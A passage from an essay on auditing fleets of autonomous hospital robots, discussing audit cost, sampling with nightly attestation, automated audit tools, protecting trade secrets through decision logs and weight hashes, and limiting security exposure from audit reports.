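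A maker's own assessment is a self-report, though a false one has legal consequences. All three laws also mainly cover a product before or soon after sale. The hospital could not learn who was steering unit 17 on a particular afternoon even from a notified body's approval of the product type.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

The 51 inspections would take one technician about ten weeks, at one working day each. TestDevLab, which sells audits, estimates that an AI Act audit takes 8 to 12 weeks and a conformity assessment 6 to 12 months. A small operator could reasonably object that this work costs more than the robots are worth.

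The answer is to run quick checks on every robot and labour-intensive ones on a sample. The integrator could collect attestation reports from all 200 robots every night, and the auditor could open only a random selection and those that failed. The nightly check would need a false-alarm rate far below 1%, because at 1% it would flag about two unaltered robots a night. Software can also do some of the auditor's work. In the chatbot case, an automated audit took 18 hours to find all eight problems that a manual audit had found in 72 hours. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the automated audit would find a problem that the manual one had missed, and auditing a chatbot involves no physical inspection. Auditors also need to check their tools. *Who Audits Whom* cites a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that the six largest British audit firms did not formally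 monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

Makers also worry that an audit will expose trade secrets. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes logging each decision with its reason, such as stopping because a worker was 1.5 metres away. An outside reviewer could then compare the decisions with the safety rules without seeing the model's weights or training data. But the robot produces the logs, so the reviewer would still need a separate camera to show where the worker was. To identify the weights, an auditor can hash them on the maker's premises and take away only the hash. The need to protect trade secrets is a better reason to limit what auditors see in these ways than to refuse them access.

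The security objection is stronger, because an audit report that lists old software versions and unguarded maintenance accounts would help an attacker, as would a laptop stolen from the auditor. The hospital can give the auditor read-only accounts that expire on the last day of the visit, and keep the technical details in a restricted annex. The public version can still state which claims the auditor checked, when, and what the results were. If the audit finds a forgotten login that lets someone steer unit 17, the hospital should disable it that day, before anyone starts writing the report.
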